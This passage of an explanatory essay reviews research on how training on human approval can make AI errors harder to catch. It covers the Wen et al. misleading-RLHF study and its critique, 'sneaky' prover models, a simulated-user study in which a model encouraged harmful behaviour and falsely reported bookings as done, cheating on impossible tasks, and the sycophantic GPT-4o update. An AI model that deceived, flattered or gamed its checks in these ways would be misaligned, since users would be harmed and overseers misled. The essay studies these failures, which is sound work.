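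For the reading task, one reward model was trained on human verdicts on answers to questions of this kind, which Khan's team had collected for its debate research. Another was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers to their own prompts. The researchers didn't have enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule that imitated human judges. Judges in a pilot had tried an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program, so the rule rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Its verdicts matched a human judge's almost as well as another judge's did (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63).

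Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, then had three minutes to judge each reading answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the reinforcement learning.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
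|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved of their work more often. False acceptance rates rose by 18 to 24 points. These rates cover only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. The team's sampling implies roughly 100 such questions in each setting, enough that rises this large are unlikely to be chance. After training, the judges in one setting were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

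Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of judges, depending on the setting, so a few gullible judges can't explain the results. The judges also tried at least as hard with the newer work. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the newer programs and wrote slightly more tests.

The judges' comments suggest how the reading model changed after training. Both versions invented evidence, but the earlier version's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the later version invented convincing statistics. The earlier version also sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The later version argued consistently for the wrong answer and made subtler reasoning errors.

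The later programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied more on their own tests. In one case, a program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier version passed 58.3% of the official tests, yet its error was easy to find in the code. The later programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

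As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness, rewarding a program only if it passed every official test. These models became more accurate, and false acceptance rose much less. That suggests the flawed reward caused the larger rise, rather than reinforcement learning in general. However, part of the difference in the reading task may come from the scoring. The control model was not rewarded for improving its arguments, so judges often answered "unsure", which counted as not accepting the answer.

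The team also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their detector did little better than guessing, although a similar one had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. A method that catches planted flaws may therefore miss flaws that arise by accident.

### The missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll argue that much of this effect may come from faults in the training setup. When they repeated the training, the reading model answered about 98% of questions with the same letter. Even the published model that training started from answered "B" 88.5% of the time.

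The reason was in the code, which cut each passage off after 482 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads text), although passages averaged about 5,000. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it rated between 86% and 88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer. The reward model scored answers without the passage, using only the question, the two options and the argument.

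A model that must choose between two options, with no way to find out which is right, will be correct about half the time however long it trains. The reward model couldn't check the answer either, so training could only make the argument sound better. The critics say the paper never mentions these restrictions. An appendix does leave the passage out of its list of training inputs, but it also leaves it out for the model being trained, which saw at least the beginning. A reader could therefore easily take the list as shorthand.

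The critics then repaired one of the three settings, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. The reward hacking disappeared, in that the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell.

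The critics also ran a version that kept the newer model and the reasoning step but restored the original cuts to the story. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, so using the full story explains most of the improvement. But the reward hacking disappeared even with the cuts. The newer model or the reasoning step might have removed it, and the critics didn't have enough computing time to test the two separately.

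The critics' test also defines failure more narrowly than the human study did. Wen's team found that people approved of more answers while accuracy stayed roughly flat. A model that stays at 50% accuracy while its arguments become more convincing would pass the critics' test, because its accuracy hasn't fallen, but it could still mislead people more often.

Only another human study could settle this, and the critics didn't run one. Their repaired model still got 28% of its answers wrong, and nobody measured how convincing those answers were. If people had accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards, as in the original study, the share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would still have fallen from about 24% to 20%, because the model gave fewer wrong answers. So the repaired training could have produced a more reliable model whose remaining errors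 were harder to catch.

The original team replied that the restrictions were realistic because people with limited time can't check every answer against a long article. They also said that earlier debate experiments had hidden the story from judges, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts and so commonly shorten them. The critics answered that judges in the debate experiments had other information to help them assess an argument, while this reward model had none.

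The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the model being trained. Judges often see too little, as when a robot hand only appeared to grasp an object. But a developer who wants correct answers has no reason to hide the evidence from the model being trained to give them. The reading experiment is therefore good evidence about training on questions a model can't answer, but much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF.

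Unanswerable tasks also occur outside this experiment. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own evaluations on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. A developer who trained a model on such tasks and rewarded it for winning approval would also reward the responses that best hid the failure.

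The missing text affects the programming result less. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The critics doubt that this explains most of the effect, but they didn't re-run that setting. The result's main weakness as evidence about approval is that the reward came from two easy tests rather than a person's judgment. It shows that training against a narrow check can produce errors that people also miss when they check in a similar way.

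*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF increased both evaluators' satisfaction and misleading language. After training, more than 80% of answers received the top rating. On political questions, vague "weasel words" increased by about 9.8%, and true but misleading statements increased by 4.1%. The study counted misleading language but not how many readers believed it, so it doesn't show that errors became harder to detect.

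Developers might not notice a change of this kind. Wen's team warns that a developer who reads a few sample answers can be misled like any other judge. In *Aligning to Illusions*, people missed 91% of the secret swaps. Performance measures may not help much either. In the same study, standard accuracy hardly changed even when between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong, which was enough to halve the reward signal. Neither finding from that study measures the effect of training on approval.

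### When correct work becomes hard to check

Errors can also become harder to see when training doesn't reward persuasion. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded it only for reaching the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. Their mistakes included rejecting correct solutions as well as accepting wrong ones, so the drop in accuracy doesn't directly measure how often they accepted wrong solutions.

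The team then trained a small model to check solutions and a larger one to write them. The larger model earned rewards for convincing the checker, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. Over several rounds, the checker learned from both kinds of solutions.

After training, the helpful solutions were about as easy for people to check as before, and more of them were correct. The flaws in the sneaky solutions became subtler. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound apart from a single bad step, such as translating a sentence into the wrong equation. People with limited time also caught fewer of the later sneaky solutions, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The experiment shows that training can produce subtler errors when it explicitly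 rewards convincing ones. Ordinary RLHF doesn't reward being wrong, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen there.

The helpful model was also less accurate than the one trained only on correctness, a loss of accuracy known as the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) propose avoiding it by training one model to solve problems and a second to rewrite the solutions so they are easy to check, without changing the answers. For the hospital plan, the second model might set out which parts use the drug codes. That would help only if it faithfully reported what the first model had planned.

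### What users reward

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in products, but through training on users' reactions, which differ from paid contractors' verdicts.

A contractor follows written guidelines and usually judges an answer to somebody else's question. Users have an advantage because they know what they wanted and may eventually find out whether the advice worked. But most never give feedback, and those who do usually give it straight away, before they know the consequences. They can find an answer helpful because it agrees with them, even if it later turns out badly.

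Users also reveal more about themselves than contractors do. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model usually knows nothing about the contractor who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on contractors in general. A user's messages give clues about that user, so training can reward the model for behaving differently towards different people. Contractors who chat with the model before rating it can give similar clues.

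Williams's team, which included one of the critics of the reading experiment, tested this with users simulated by language models. In one setting, users talked about personal problems, and some of them rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their conversations and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained model and the original. A judge who sampled conversations at random would be unlikely to find the problem.

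In another setting, users asked the model for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. They couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The team then used a separate AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies, but the model began discouraging people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Williams and colleagues consider this harder to detect than the lies.

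In the booking result, as in the selection example, a check removed an obvious failure and left one that it didn't detect. The result gives little evidence of how often real people would reward such behaviour, because the researchers designed the simulated users' reactions. The team argues that its results would matter even if only a small minority of users reacted this way.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a milder version on real users of Meta's chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict when a user would add a heart-shaped "Love" reaction to a message, which happens about 0.1% of the time. They combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety. When they gave the Love reward its highest weight, users left 28% more hearts, but the helpfulness score fell by 16%.

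The share of the model's messages containing "bye" also rose, from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes repeated the word at every turn. Users tend to add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before.

Such a conversation is evidence that approval can rise while quality falls, but not that flaws become subtle, because anyone who reads it can see that something is wrong. But Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. A pleasant answer with a factual mistake could therefore get as high a Love score as a correct one, and only the helpfulness reward would be left to discourage the mistake.

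### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem in a released product. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

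OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

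OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before the release, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI trained the model partly on users' reactions and then used users' reactions to check it, so the trial had the same flaw as the training data. If people like being agreed with, a more agreeable model will do well in both training and the trial. The expert testers used a different standard and noticed a problem, although they couldn't say exactly what it was.

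This case is strong evidence that a harmful change can pass through a large company's review process, but weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once. It doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs-up reward, which would have shown how much that reward contributed. The flaw was also hard to see only under review conditions, since it became clear within days of the release.

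### Whether AI errors are harder to spot than human ones

People make subtle errors too, so approval training would be less worrying if AI errors were no harder to catch than human ones. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to catch, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. One reason is that AI outputs may share more errors with one another, which makes evidence from many papers harder to combine. Their other reasons concern how easily a reviewer can spot an error in a single piece of work.

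They argue first that AI work is more strongly optimised for approval. Human researchers also revise their papers to please reviewers, but reinforcement learning optimises for approval over a huge number of outputs, and the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Of their reasons, this one has the most direct measurements. Wen's team measured a rise in false acceptance, though largely in a setup where the model couldn't find the right answer, and the booking experiment, which used simulated users, found that behaviour became subtler. Neither study compared AI errors with human ones.

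AI systems may also make unfamiliar mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that writes a test for hidden goals and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested can work out what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check the file name. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so information might leak in ways a person would never look for.

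But a mistake can be easier to notice because it is unfamiliar. A chatbot that says goodbye at every turn stands out more than one that makes an ordinary factual error. People may also find errors that AI systems miss, as human programmers did with GPT-4's bugs, although GPT-4 had been asked to write those bugs. A direct test would give the same reviewers a mix of naturally occurring human and AI errors of similar seriousness and compare how many of each they found.

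The third reason is that AI systems can produce research faster than people can review it, which increases the total number of errors and the pressure to check each piece quickly. In the study of a software company that doubled its output, people increasingly approved changes without comment. This supports the claim about pressure but doesn't show that more errors got through. Larger volume also makes a given reviewer less likely to inspect the place that contains an error, though it doesn't make any particular error more subtle.

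Finally, an AI system might use arguments that people can't follow, perhaps because they depend on unfamiliar concepts or on patterns in more data than anyone could read. The mathematics experiment showed a mild version of this, as people with 45 seconds to check solutions to school problems could no longer understand them. Some of them might have managed with more time. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about arguments that a reviewer couldn't understand however long they had.

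Reviewers can at least tell when they don't understand an argument. Judges who found the control model's arguments unconvincing often answered "unsure", and a careful reviewer could likewise refuse to approve an argument they didn't understand. This protects them only if they can realistically refuse. If the last 50 incomprehensible proposals worked, a company that rejects the next one may lose money or fall behind a competitor, and its reviewers may start approving proposals based on the system's record.

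Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors in current AI work are still fairly easy to catch. They note that science has often recovered from poor judgement because later experiments exposed the mistakes. The GPT-4o update was similar, because ordinary use revealed the flaw and OpenAI could restore the old model. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research on much more capable systems can't depend on discovering mistakes later, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system, and the first clear sign of the error might be a catastrophe.
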